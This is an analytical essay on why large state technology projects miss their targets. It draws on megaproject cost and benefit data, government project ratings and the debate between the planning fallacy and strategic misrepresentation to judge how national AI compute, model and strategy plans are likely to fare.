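# Why Large State Technology Projects Stall, and What Their Record Predicts for National AI Plans

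## What counts as a state technology project, and what it means for one to stall

A state technology project is a government's attempt to give its country a technology, or a place to develop one, backed with money, land, law or its own staff. Many of the newest concern artificial intelligence. By mid-2026, 67 countries were backing 184 projects intended to make them more self-reliant in AI, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The count leaves out the United States, China and most projects that began before December 2022. Nearly all of these projects are too new for anyone to know how they will end. Governments made similar promises about older projects, and enough time has passed to see whether they kept them, so the record of those projects is the best available guide.

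That record covers three kinds of project. A technology city is a new town or district that a state plans in order to attract technology firms, researchers and residents. Examples include Konza, the Kenyan government's project south-east of Nairobi, and Abu Dhabi's Masdar City. A national digital programme is a government project to build one software system or digital service for a whole country. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes one such programme, Bhashini, an AI translation platform that puts digital content and services into India's many languages. Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a state funds, hosts or controls to depend less on foreign providers. For example, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists a cloud that Abu Dhabi's government sponsors inside the emirate, with more than 4,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models.

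State technology projects differ enormously in size. In *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2014) uses the word megaproject for ventures that typically cost more than $1 billion, take many years and involve many public and private parties. The Abu Dhabi cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion, is well above that cost. The same CNAS list includes a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. Both projects have state backing and a public promise, which outsiders can check if it includes a quantity and a date.

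### Four ways to miss a target

A project stalls when it fails to reach its stated target by its stated date. A stalled project is late, shrunk, repurposed or abandoned. Suppose a government data centre is due to open in 2028. The project is late if the centre opens in 2031, and shrunk if it opens on time with half the promised accelerators. It is repurposed if the owner ends up renting the halls to a bank for ordinary record-keeping. It is abandoned if the builders leave and nobody replaces them, even if the government never announces that the project has ended.

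Real projects often combine these forms of stalling, which can be hard to tell apart at the time. In 2029, a late data centre and an abandoned one are both unfinished buildings, and it becomes clear only later which is which. A count of projects that missed their deadlines is therefore more reliable than a count of projects that have been abandoned.

This definition counts a project as stalled if it arrives a year late and then serves millions of people, though few would call it a failure. It does not count a project that opens on time at twice the planned price. Flyvbjerg also lists cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls as separate problems. Governments revise their plans, and a project that meets its third revised date has still missed its first, so it makes sense to judge each project against the first target that the government published with both a quantity and a date. A plan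 with neither cannot stall under this definition, so any tally of stalls will miss the vaguest plans, and officials who fear embarrassment have a reason to keep their plans vague.

### Output and outcome

A building can be finished without being useful, and evaluators of foreign aid have long had terms for this distinction. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines an output as a product, capital good or service that results from a project, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for charities, uses the example of a well. Digging the well is an activity, and the well itself is an output. Whether villagers drink from it or keep walking to the river is a question about the outcome.

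The line between outputs and outcomes is less clear than the example suggests. INTRAC points out that some definitions count early changes in people, such as what trainees learned on a course, as outputs. The OECD's definition does too. A narrower usage works better for technology projects. The output is the finished technology, working at its stated size. The outcome is that its intended users use it as promised. A benefit shortfall is the gap between the use or gain a project promised and what it delivered once built.

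The OECD adds that the team carrying out a project controls its outputs but mostly not its outcomes, which explains much of the trouble. A ministry can order a contractor to finish a laboratory and withhold payment until it does, but it cannot order a foreign company to move in or make a doctor trust a new records system.

### Announced, funded, built, used

A state technology project can go through four stages. It is announced when a government names it in public. It is funded when those paying formally commit the money to build it, which financiers call the final investment decision. A figure in a minister's speech does not count. The project is built when it works at its stated size, and used when the promised users take it up at the promised level. A campus built in phases can be at all four stages at once, with tenants in the first building and no money for the fifth, so each phase should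 be assessed separately.

In CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon classify projects on a similar scale. They include a project only if it has a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding, and a material contribution from the state. They warn that projects with the status "announced" may never materialise. Their top status, "operational", requires only that services be at least partially available, so a machine that a handful of people have tried could have the same status as one with a waiting list.

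| Step | What has to have happened | What an outsider can check | Nearest CNAS status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government has named the project in public | Speeches, strategies, memoranda | Announced |
| Funded | Funders have formally committed the money to build | Budget laws, loan agreements, signed contracts | In procurement or in development |
| Built | The thing works at its stated size | Inspections, performance tests | Operational, if complete |
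| Used | The promised users take it up at the promised level | Occupancy, active accounts, hours of computing | None |

An invented case shows how a project can pass three steps and fail the fourth. In 2027 a government announces a national computing centre with 10,000 accelerators, to open by the end of 2029, and promises that the country's universities and start-ups will use 70 per cent of its capacity in its first year. Parliament votes $500 million in early 2028. The contractor finishes in December 2029, within budget, and all 10,000 accelerators pass their tests.

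A year has 8,760 hours, so in 2030 the centre can supply 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million accelerator-hours. The promised use is 70 per cent of that, or 61.3 million hours. But because the application form takes weeks and few of the start-ups have an engineer who can move their software across, users take only 13.1 million hours, or 15 per cent of capacity. The benefit shortfall is 48.2 million hours, which is 79 per cent of the promised use. With the $500 million spread over five years and another $50 million a year for power and staff, the centre costs $150 million a year. That is $11.42 for each hour used, compared with $2.45 at the promised level of use.

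The centre never stalled on its hardware target, but it shrank, and so stalled on its use target. Anyone who wrote up the project on opening day would have recorded a success, and a forecast based on that write-up would repeat the mistake.

### Forecasting from the plan and forecasting from the record

A forecaster can estimate how a state technology project will turn out by studying its plan, including the budget, the schedule, the team and the obstacles that the planners can foresee. The forecaster can also set the plan aside and look at what happened to similar projects. The past cases treated as comparable are the reference class, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the base rate. If 100 comparable computing centres have opened and 30 reached their promised level of use on time, the base rate for that result is 30 per cent, and a new centre about which nothing else is known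 has roughly a 30 per cent chance of achieving it.

The best-known illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but it had not occurred to him to use it, and his estimate was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and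 finished eight years later.

Kahneman calls the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. He admits that the close match between Fox's figures and the result was a fluke, and one story proves little. He argues more generally that a big project can go wrong in very many ways, each too unlikely to appear in the plan, but the chance that at least one happens is high. The record of past projects already includes the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials that no planner would have written down.

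Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, adds a political reason. Promoters sometimes understate costs and overstate benefits on purpose to win approval, and a forecast that starts from past results does not depend on their honesty. He also describes an experiment in which students entering college expected, on average, to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. Researchers first reminded a second group of something both groups already knew, by asking about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and the average expected rating fell by 20 per cent.

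The weak point of the outside view is choosing which past projects to compare against. Flyvbjerg wants this reference class broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that the cases are comparable. He concedes that this is harder for unfamiliar technology and that past cases may not predict an extreme result. An AI data centre resembles a supercomputer in its equipment, a power station in its demands on the grid, and a technology city in its need for customers who have not yet signed. Each comparison could produce a different base rate, so two careful forecasters may disagree only because they chose different classes.

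A base rate also applies only to the outcome it measures. Fox's figures covered finishing a textbook but not its later use in schools. By the time the textbook was complete, the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and no school ever used it.

### The forms that national AI plans take

The term "national AI plan" covers several quite different things. Of the projects on CNAS's list, 59 per cent concern infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data, with some in more than one group. Ownership matters as much as subject, because it determines who can move a project from one step to the next.

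The simplest arrangement is a publicly owned supercomputer, which a state buys, installs at a university or national laboratory, and shares among researchers. Examples include Germany's JUPITER, Britain's Isambard-AI and, at a small scale, France's Adastra2, which added 112 AMD accelerators to an existing national machine for €25 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, and 2 in South Asia, excluding planned machines. The Cape Town centre follows the same arrangement, and its organisers have set targets for use as well as hardware. They aim for about 100 users in the first year and 300 across at least five institutions by the third.

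In other cases a company builds and owns the data centre, and the state improves the terms with grants, land or tax credits. Britain's AI Growth Zones, which *Sovereign AI for 6G* (2025) describes as a way to attract investment in data centres, work this way. So do the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres that European-led consortia are to build. Tarre (2026) reports in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* that some governments work through state-owned telecoms groups or utilities, while others back local cloud firms. The article follows the largest chip supplier's sales pitch, so it is better evidence of what governments can buy than of what they need.

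In a foreign-built campus, the host country supplies the site, the power and the permission, and a foreign company brings the technology. OpenAI has announced partnerships under its Stargate programme with countries that include the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Argentina, according to Stanford HAI. The Emirati plan is for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The last step of the chain, use, needs particular care here. If the government promised computing for its own hospitals and universities, the test is whether they use it, even if foreign customers keep the campus busy.

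National models are AI systems that a state pays to have trained or adapted, usually for local languages. Most of those with a disclosed starting point are adapted from foreign models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. Others are trained from scratch. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days of computing during a project of roughly four months. When a model can be built that quickly, forecasters have little reason to worry about whether it will be finished and much more reason to ask who will use it. One user is the Swiss canton of Ticino, which adapted the country's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents.

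The last kind is the strategy document, in which a government sets targets for some or all of the above. In June 2026 Keir Starmer announced a British sovereign compute strategy alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). Stanford HAI cautions that its map of national strategies records policy intent rather than progress, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds a significant gap between ambitious strategies and working capacity. A strategy on its own has reached only the first step, but it is useful to a forecaster because it often supplies the quantity and the date.

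Most countries mix these forms. India's IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.14 billion, combines state-backed computing with models from private firms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that much of the country's AI work still runs on American cloud services. A single probability for "India's AI plan" would mean little, because the supercomputers, the models and the private data centres each need their own reference class and may each be on a different step.

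## How often large public projects meet their targets

Bent Flyvbjerg has compared the plans of big projects with their results since the 1990s, and his database is the largest of its kind. By 2023 it held more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5 per cent of them had met their initial estimates of cost and time, and 0.5 per cent had also delivered the promised benefits, according to The Economist's *From high-speed rail to the Olympics, why do big projects go wrong?* (2023). Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier gave newer figures, for more than 22,000 projects, in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Half came in on budget or better, 8 per cent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered their benefits.

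The database covers a wide mix of projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) report in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* that average size ranges from $35 million to $19.5 billion across project types, so many of the projects are far smaller than a megaproject. Some belong to businesses rather than governments. Of the 11,011 projects with comparable cost data, 5,360 are IT projects.

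The published figures also imply that between 42 and 92 per cent of projects were late, assuming that Budzier's percentages all refer to the same set of projects. Half were on budget, but only 8 per cent were both on budget and on time, so 42 per cent were on budget but late. The half that went over budget could all have been late, or none of them.

That assumption is weakest for the 0.5 per cent. The full test requires records of planned and actual cost, time and benefits, and benefit records are scarce. Neither The Economist nor the Project Management Institute gives the number of projects with all three. If it were 1,000, the 0.5 per cent would be five projects.

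The figure at least improves on an older one from the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, where Flyvbjerg reasoned that about one megaproject in ten is on budget, one in ten on schedule and one in ten on benefits, so about one in a thousand manages all three. Multiplying the rates works only if the three results are unrelated. But a late project usually pays its staff and contractors for longer, so projects that stay on schedule should also stay on budget more often than they would by chance.

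### Why an earlier sample looked worse

Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* gives results for an earlier sample of 3,022 projects, and they are considerably worse.

| Projects in the sample | On budget or better | Also on time | Also on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,022 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| More than 16,000 | 49% (of the 11,011 with comparable cost data) | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| More than 22,000 | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |

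The improvement in the table is more likely to come from a change in the mix of projects than from better project management. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) breaks down an intermediate version of the database by project type. In that version, 59 per cent of IT projects were on budget, compared with 42 per cent of roads, 29 per cent of buildings, 29 per cent of rail projects, 26 per cent of dams and 3 per cent of nuclear power stations. IT accounted for 5,403 of the 11,735 projects. Weighting each type by its number of projects gives 48 per cent on budget overall and 39 per cent without IT.

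A sample made up mostly of rail lines, dams and buildings would give a figure close to the earlier 27 per cent. This is an inference, because Saïd Business School does not break its 3,022 projects down by type. The differences in the last column deserve even less weight, because 0.2 per cent of 3,022 is about six projects.

The pooled percentage depends heavily on which records the researchers happened to obtain. Percentages for single project types are steadier and more useful to forecasters.

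### How researchers measure an overrun

Cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, with inflation removed. A ratio of 1.3 means the project cost 30 per cent more than estimated. Choosing which estimate to use is difficult because a large project has several over its life.

Suppose a government announces a $600 million national data centre. The cabinet later approves a budget of $1 billion, the ministry signs contracts for $1.2 billion, and the final bill is $1.32 billion, all in constant prices. The overrun is 120 per cent against the announcement, 32 per cent against the approved budget and 10 per cent against the contracts. Flyvbjerg measures from the final investment decision, here the cabinet's approval, so he would record 32 per cent.

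Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate available when a project was approved, for a reason that goes back to the paper that started the debate. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information at the time. Later estimates could not have informed their decision. As Flyvbjerg and his co-authors recount in *Megaprojects and Risk*, the managers of Denmark's Great Belt and Øresund links wanted to measure from a later budget, drawn up after the project companies had taken charge and politicians had approved design changes, some of them to protect the environment. The managers did not want to answer for costs that politicians had added, which is reasonable if the aim is to judge managers.

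The choice of starting point can reverse the result. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* divides each project into the period between the formal decision and the start of construction, and construction itself. On average, costs rose by 19.7 per cent in the first period and fell by 4.5 per cent in the second. Measuring only from the start of construction would therefore suggest that Dutch projects tend to come in under budget.

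Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) observe in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that governments often commit to projects in practice well before the formal vote on the final investment decision, and that overruns measured from that earlier point are typically much higher.

The database can miss projects that stall. It has no overrun to record for a technology city that a president announces but no one funds, and no final cost for a project that builders abandon halfway. A data centre announced for 2027, approved in 2028 with a new opening date of 2030, and opened in 2030 would count as on time, although it opened three years after the date first published. But the 8.5 per cent of projects that met their targets also leaves out projects that only overspent, so the remaining 91.5 per cent did not all stall.

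### Cost and benefit together

Records of benefits are so scarce that the best published analysis of them covers far fewer projects than the whole database. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examines 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. It has cost data for 1,603 of these and benefit data for 786, but both for only 327. Tests on the full sample and on the 327 gave similar results.

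Actual costs averaged 39 per cent above the estimates, and benefits averaged 6 per cent below. Roads account for 532 of the 786 benefit records, and their forecasts were only 4 per cent too high, which keeps the average shortfall small. Rail lines attracted 34 per cent fewer passengers than planners expected and cost 40 per cent more. In 80 per cent of projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was one of the exceptions. It cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent higher than forecast, and it made a profit.

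Flyvbjerg and Bester measure benefits in the first year of operation, or as close to it as the records allow. Critics have objected that new infrastructure needs time to attract users. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects with a weak first year usually stay weak, and cite the Channel Tunnel, where passenger numbers more than five years after opening were 45 per cent of the forecast for the opening year. It is unclear whether the same holds for a computing centre, since a new service can gain or lose users much faster than a railway. Their study covers bridges, buildings, rapid bus lines, dams, power plants, rail, roads and tunnels, but not IT systems or technology cities.

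### The dispute over the data

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, the construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) fiercely criticized the 2002 paper and the work that followed it, questioning the paper's methods and its explanation of why costs rise. Forster (2018) quotes their objections in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. The 2002 sample held 258 transport projects built in 20 countries between 1910 and 1998, when builders completed thousands of others. Governments approve projects with estimates of differing detail, so the "decision to build" does not mark the same point everywhere. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited Terrill and Danks's study of 836 Australian transport projects, in which 66 per cent came in on or under budget.

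Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said in 2002 that their sample was probably unrepresentative. They argued that this made their results too favourable, because organisations that keep good records tend to run projects well, managers withhold embarrassing figures, and those who do release figures can choose the most flattering ones. They agreed that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors, but said they were judging decisions.

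The reply is persuasive on the baseline but weaker on the sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that a sample is large enough once its results are statistically significant, but results can be significant even if the projects in the sample differ from the ones left out. Their argument about record-keeping is plausible, but there is also reason to expect bias in the other direction, because some of the data come from auditors' reports and auditors have good reason to look hardest at projects in trouble.

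Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the dispute in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, writing that the evidence for Flyvbjerg's psychological explanation rested on artefacts of method. In *The cost performance of transportation projects*, Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) used the records of a single public authority in Hong Kong to track estimates from the approved budget to the final account.

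A better test of the sampling problem is to count every project in a complete population. Chapman (2024) did this in *Project delivery performance* for all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Chapman, who works at the Oxford business school where Flyvbjerg taught, complains that scholars presume projects fail and that Flyvbjerg's data are not open to inspection. Chapman's list of schemes is public. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that sources often insist on confidentiality, which may well be true, but outsiders still cannot remove the business projects or the small ones from Flyvbjerg's data and recalculate.

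Of the 134 schemes for which Chapman had cost data, 42 per cent were on or under budget, the same share that Budzier and Flyvbjerg report for 2,250 roads around the world. This match suggests that the database is not badly skewed on this measure for roads, but it proves little about dams or software.

The two sides describe such results differently. Chapman emphasises the median scheme, which went over budget by only 2.4 per cent. The mean overrun in the same data was 10.4 per cent, because a few schemes went far over. The agency as a whole still spent slightly less than planned, because 10 of the 11 schemes with budgets of £150 million or more came in under budget. The total is therefore more useful to a treasury paying for all the schemes than to a minister approving one, who should consider the spread of results.

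The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Chapman compared each road scheme's benefit-cost ratio, the value of its benefits divided by its costs, with the forecast made at approval. The ratio fell short of the forecast in 67 per cent of cases, yet 93 per cent of schemes were worth more than they cost. If success means being worth the cost and also on budget, 37 per cent of schemes succeeded. Allowing them to exceed the budget by up to a tenth raises that to 55 per cent.

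Chapman also found that the share of schemes on or under budget rose from 33 per cent among those completed between 2001 and 2008 to 61 per cent among those completed between 2009 and 2016, but Flyvbjerg and Bester found no reduction in forecasting errors over time. Chapman credits changes in policy and practice, such as better estimating and the use of lessons from finished schemes, though his data cannot separate these from other causes. He studied one experienced agency that repeatedly built the same kind of thing, with a median scheme cost of £21.2 million, and a government building its first AI supercomputer has few of those advantages.

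### Ratings of projects under way

Some governments publish assessments of unfinished projects. In the UK, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) does this. Its *Major Projects Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 189 projects in the government's major projects portfolio at the end of March 2026, with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion. NISTA rates 29 of them green, 109 amber and 34 red, and exempts the other 17 from being rated or from having their rating published. Only 22 of the 189 are classed as information and communications technology.

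A rating expresses how likely a project is to meet its objectives on time and within budget if nobody deals with its current problems. The official in charge of the project usually supplies the rating, but NISTA substitutes its own if it has supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months. NISTA stresses that red does not mean failure, and that projects often turn red while their managers are resetting their plans. Resets also make stalls harder to count, because a project may turn green against its new schedule after missing the old one.

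The 42 projects that left the portfolio during the year are better evidence of outcomes. Departments reported that 26 had delivered their objectives. Of the rest, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion and one was replaced. Only three of the 42 were rated red when they left, so at least four of the seven that closed early were not.

Annual snapshots also overrepresent long projects compared with a count of all projects started. Military projects in the portfolio last 20.3 years on average and service reforms 7.3 years, so a typical military project appears in nearly three times as many annual reports. NISTA's portfolio shrank to about 80 projects in April 2026, which will make the next set of ratings hard to compare with this one.

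The Australian Government's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* (2026) is narrower in scope and closer to national digital programmes. It covers 103 projects in 43 agencies, worth A$9.7 billion. Among those in the top two tiers of risk and importance, 60 per cent had a confidence rating of "Medium-High" or "High", and none had "Low". Ratings changed quickly, however. Of the 52 projects rated in both 2025 and 2026, ten fell from "Medium-High" or "High" to "Medium" or below, and ten moved the other way.

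The same report shows that official definitions of success can be generous. Eighteen projects closed during the year, and the Australian Government describes all of them as successfully delivered. Yet 40 per cent of closed projects spent less than half their budgets. Some had saved money by using existing contracts, but others had cut or postponed part of their scope, or had closed because early work showed that the proposed system was not viable. Closing an unviable project early is sensible management, but the project may still count as a stall.

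A confidence rating is a forecast, often made by someone with a stake in the rating. Calculating a base rate from these ratings would require following every project rated amber in a given year to its end and counting how many met their original targets. NISTA's new Early Warning System, an AI tool that flags projects likely to turn red, does not provide this base rate because it predicts ratings, not outcomes.

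### Samples closer to technology projects

Neither breakdown of the Oxford database has a category for technology cities, science parks or AI data centres. The nearest categories are IT, with 59 per cent of projects on or under budget, buildings, with 29 per cent, and electricity transmission, with 63 per cent. A sovereign compute project involves all three kinds of work, and buildings met their budgets least often. Most IT projects met their budgets, but a minority had such enormous overruns that the average was 73 per cent.

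The best-known estimate for government IT in poorer countries comes from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), he estimated that 35 per cent of projects were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. Total failures never came into use or were abandoned at once, while partial failures missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects. The estimate is more than 20 years old and rests on a small base of case reports and surveys, and Heeks had no fixed budget or date to measure each project against. But because it includes systems that never worked, it is closer to a count of stalls than Flyvbjerg's figures are.

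Studies of special economic zones, areas where a state offers firms lighter rules or taxes, have mostly measured growth rather than whether zones met their targets. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) used satellite images of night-time light to track activity in 346 zones in 22 countries. It found that zones struggled to sustain their growth and that raising a zone's technological level was difficult. These findings are a warning for planners of technology cities, but they do not show how often zones met their own targets, since a zone can grow quickly and still create far fewer jobs than promised.

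New cities and science parks are harder to include in such a sample because few have a single completion date, and many governments revise the promised population or number of tenants along the way. A forecaster has to assemble the reference class by hand from projects whose first published target is traceable.

### Choosing a figure

| Question | Figure to start from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
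| Will an approved project keep to its budget? | The share for its own type, such as 59% for IT and 29% for buildings (Budzier and Flyvbjerg) | Mixes public and private projects |
| Will an approved project open late? | Between 42% and 92%, derived from Project Management Institute | Very wide, and measured from approval |
| Will it meet its cost, time and benefit targets? | About 0.5% (Project Management Institute) | Unknown number of projects behind it |
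| Will enough people use it? | The average for its type, such as 34% below forecast for rail (Flyvbjerg and Bester) | No technology projects |
| Is a live project in trouble now? | Its official confidence rating | Often self-assessed |
| Will an announced project win approval? | None of these | Unapproved projects leave no overrun to measure |

The last row limits what anyone can say about a plan that has only been announced. Its chance of opening on time is the chance that funders approve it, multiplied by the chance that an approved project is on time. Budzier's figures put the second of these between 8 and 58 per cent. If a forecaster guesses that 60 per cent of announced computing centres win approval, the combined chance is between 5 and 35 per cent.

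## Why the targets are set too high

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* found that the final cost exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of 258 transport projects. If planners simply guessed badly, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them. Researchers offer two main explanations for this bias. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners are sincerely too optimistic, a tendency they named the planning fallacy. Bent Flyvbjerg argues that planners of big projects also distort their figures on purpose to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation.

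Planners who honestly believe their targets may revise them after seeing how similar projects turned out, but those who distort the figures deliberately may already know that record and will stop only if the distortion hurts their own interests.

### Planners who believe their own figures

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, trace the planning fallacy to what Kahneman later called the inside view. People rely heavily on what they know about the case at hand, even when they know little, and neglect the record of similar cases.

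A planner breaks the project into tasks, estimates how long each will take if nothing goes wrong, and adds up the results. The planner leaves out possible setbacks because each looks too unlikely. Suppose a new data centre faces 20 independent hazards, such as a strike or a late transformer, and each has a 5 per cent chance of delaying it. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The schedule therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of slipping, even though the planner was right that each hazard was unlikely.

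Many planners add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky think they rarely add enough, because people adjust their original figure only slightly. Close knowledge of a project can make the estimate worse by hiding the project's similarity to others. An official working on a country's first AI computing centre could easily conclude that no past project is comparable. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking people by what percentage a project will exceed its budget. This is more likely to make them think of past overruns than asking how much the project will cost, which leads them to price its parts.

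They also observe that people often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for doing so. Deliberate distortion cannot easily explain these cases, because a planner who would be penalized for a low estimate has no reason to invent one.

### Planners who know better

Strategic misrepresentation usually begins with competition for money. Several agencies want funds from one budget, and the treasury favours proposals with low costs and high benefits. An agency that submits realistic figures loses to one that does not, so officials learn to understate costs and overstate benefits. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, sums this up as a formula: underestimated costs plus overestimated benefits equal funding. The true cost emerges after construction has begun, and governments rarely abandon a half-built project merely because it is over budget.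 Kahneman later accepted that some planners count on this.

Promoters can mislead without giving a false number. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* describes "salami tactics", in which promoters leave out safety measures or geological risks and add them slice by slice after approval. They can also present the best case as the expected one. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the Channel Tunnel's owner, told investors that 10 per cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

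Some of the people involved have admitted to distortion. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US public transport projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers to please a local elected official. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his sample was small.

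### Telling error from deceit

The Eurotunnel prospectus fits either explanation, and so does much of the other evidence. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue for deceit partly because they found no improvement in cost estimates over 70 years. They thought it implausible that a whole profession would stay naively optimistic for so long. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied to Flyvbjerg in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 that experts do not necessarily learn from their own or other people's mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky had already compared errors of judgment to visual illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows about them. Decades of low estimates are therefore weak evidence of lying.

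Honest errors can also produce a one-sided record when a government chooses among proposals. Suppose five cities propose computing centres that would each cost $1 billion, and honest planners produce estimates equally likely to fall anywhere between $800 million and $1.2 billion. The government picks the proposal with the lowest estimate, which will be about $867 million on average. A centre with that estimate goes over budget by 15 per cent, although nobody lied and the five estimates were unbiased as a group. Errors of this size would explain only part of the average overrun of 45 per cent that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found for rail.

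A better test compares planners who gain more from a low cost estimate with planners who gain less. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, so a road department has less need to win support for each project, while rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote. The average cost overrun was 20 per cent for roads, less than half the figure for rail, as one would expect if planners distort estimates to win approval. But railways and tunnels may also be harder to estimate than roads, and the data do not show how much each cause contributes.

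The most direct evidence that officials knowingly set targets too high would be internal figures that contradict the public ones. If a ministry announces that a data centre will open in 2028 while internally planning for 2031, sincere optimism cannot explain the gap. Officials have good reason to keep such figures private, so outsiders will seldom see them.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg continued their argument after the exchange in print. Kahneman wanted to see political pressure for himself, so Flyvbjerg arranged for him to interview senior officials at the Regional Plan Association in New York, whose work includes forecasts for very large transport investments. The two men agreed that optimism is present almost everywhere and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and the political pressure rise. Flyvbjerg thinks most big projects face high pressure. This is plausible, but his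 databases record only estimates and results, so they cannot confirm that planners intended to mislead. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) also describes a case between optimism and deliberate distortion, in which planners sincerely come to believe the figures that suit them.

The remedies for deceit are harsher than those for optimism. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends strict audits of forecasts, criminal penalties for deliberately misleading ones, and that the institution proposing a project share the financial risk with the one approving it.

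### Could low estimates do good?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that planners' ignorance could be useful. Planners underestimate a project's difficulties and so begin work that they would otherwise have refused. By the time the difficulties appear, it is too late to withdraw, and people find solutions they had not known they could find. Planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ingenuity, and the two errors offset each other. Hirschman called this the hiding hand.

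Hirschman based the idea of the hiding hand on 11 projects. One of his favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in Pakistan, which even Lavagnon Ika, a project management scholar who defends the hiding hand, describes as a disastrous failure. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, a law professor, tested the idea on the 327 public projects for which Flyvbjerg had both cost and benefit data. If Hirschman was right, unexpected benefits should usually outweigh unexpected costs, but they did so in only 22 per cent of the projects. One of these was Germany's Karlsruhe–Bretten light-rail line, which cost 78 per cent more than planned but had benefits 158 per cent above the forecast.

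Ika surveyed World Bank supervisors about 161 projects and reached the opposite result, finding the planning fallacy in only 3 per cent and the hiding hand about four times as often. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) objects that Ika relied on what supervisors remembered and felt about their own projects. Ika also counted scores of 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced a 57 per cent success rate. Both objections are strong, and measured costs and benefits are better evidence than recollections.

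Still, a weaker version of Hirschman's idea is compatible with Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test. They compared projects with their forecasts, but a project can fall short of its forecast and still be worthwhile. A project expected to cost $1 billion and yield $2 billion might instead cost $1.4 billion and yield $1.9 billion. It would count against the hiding hand, yet the country would be $500 million better off. Chapman's English road schemes often followed this pattern, since most fell short of their forecast returns but 93 per cent were worth more than they cost. But an accurate forecast would also have justified such a project, so ignorance helps only if planners are so timid that they would otherwise have turned down a good one.

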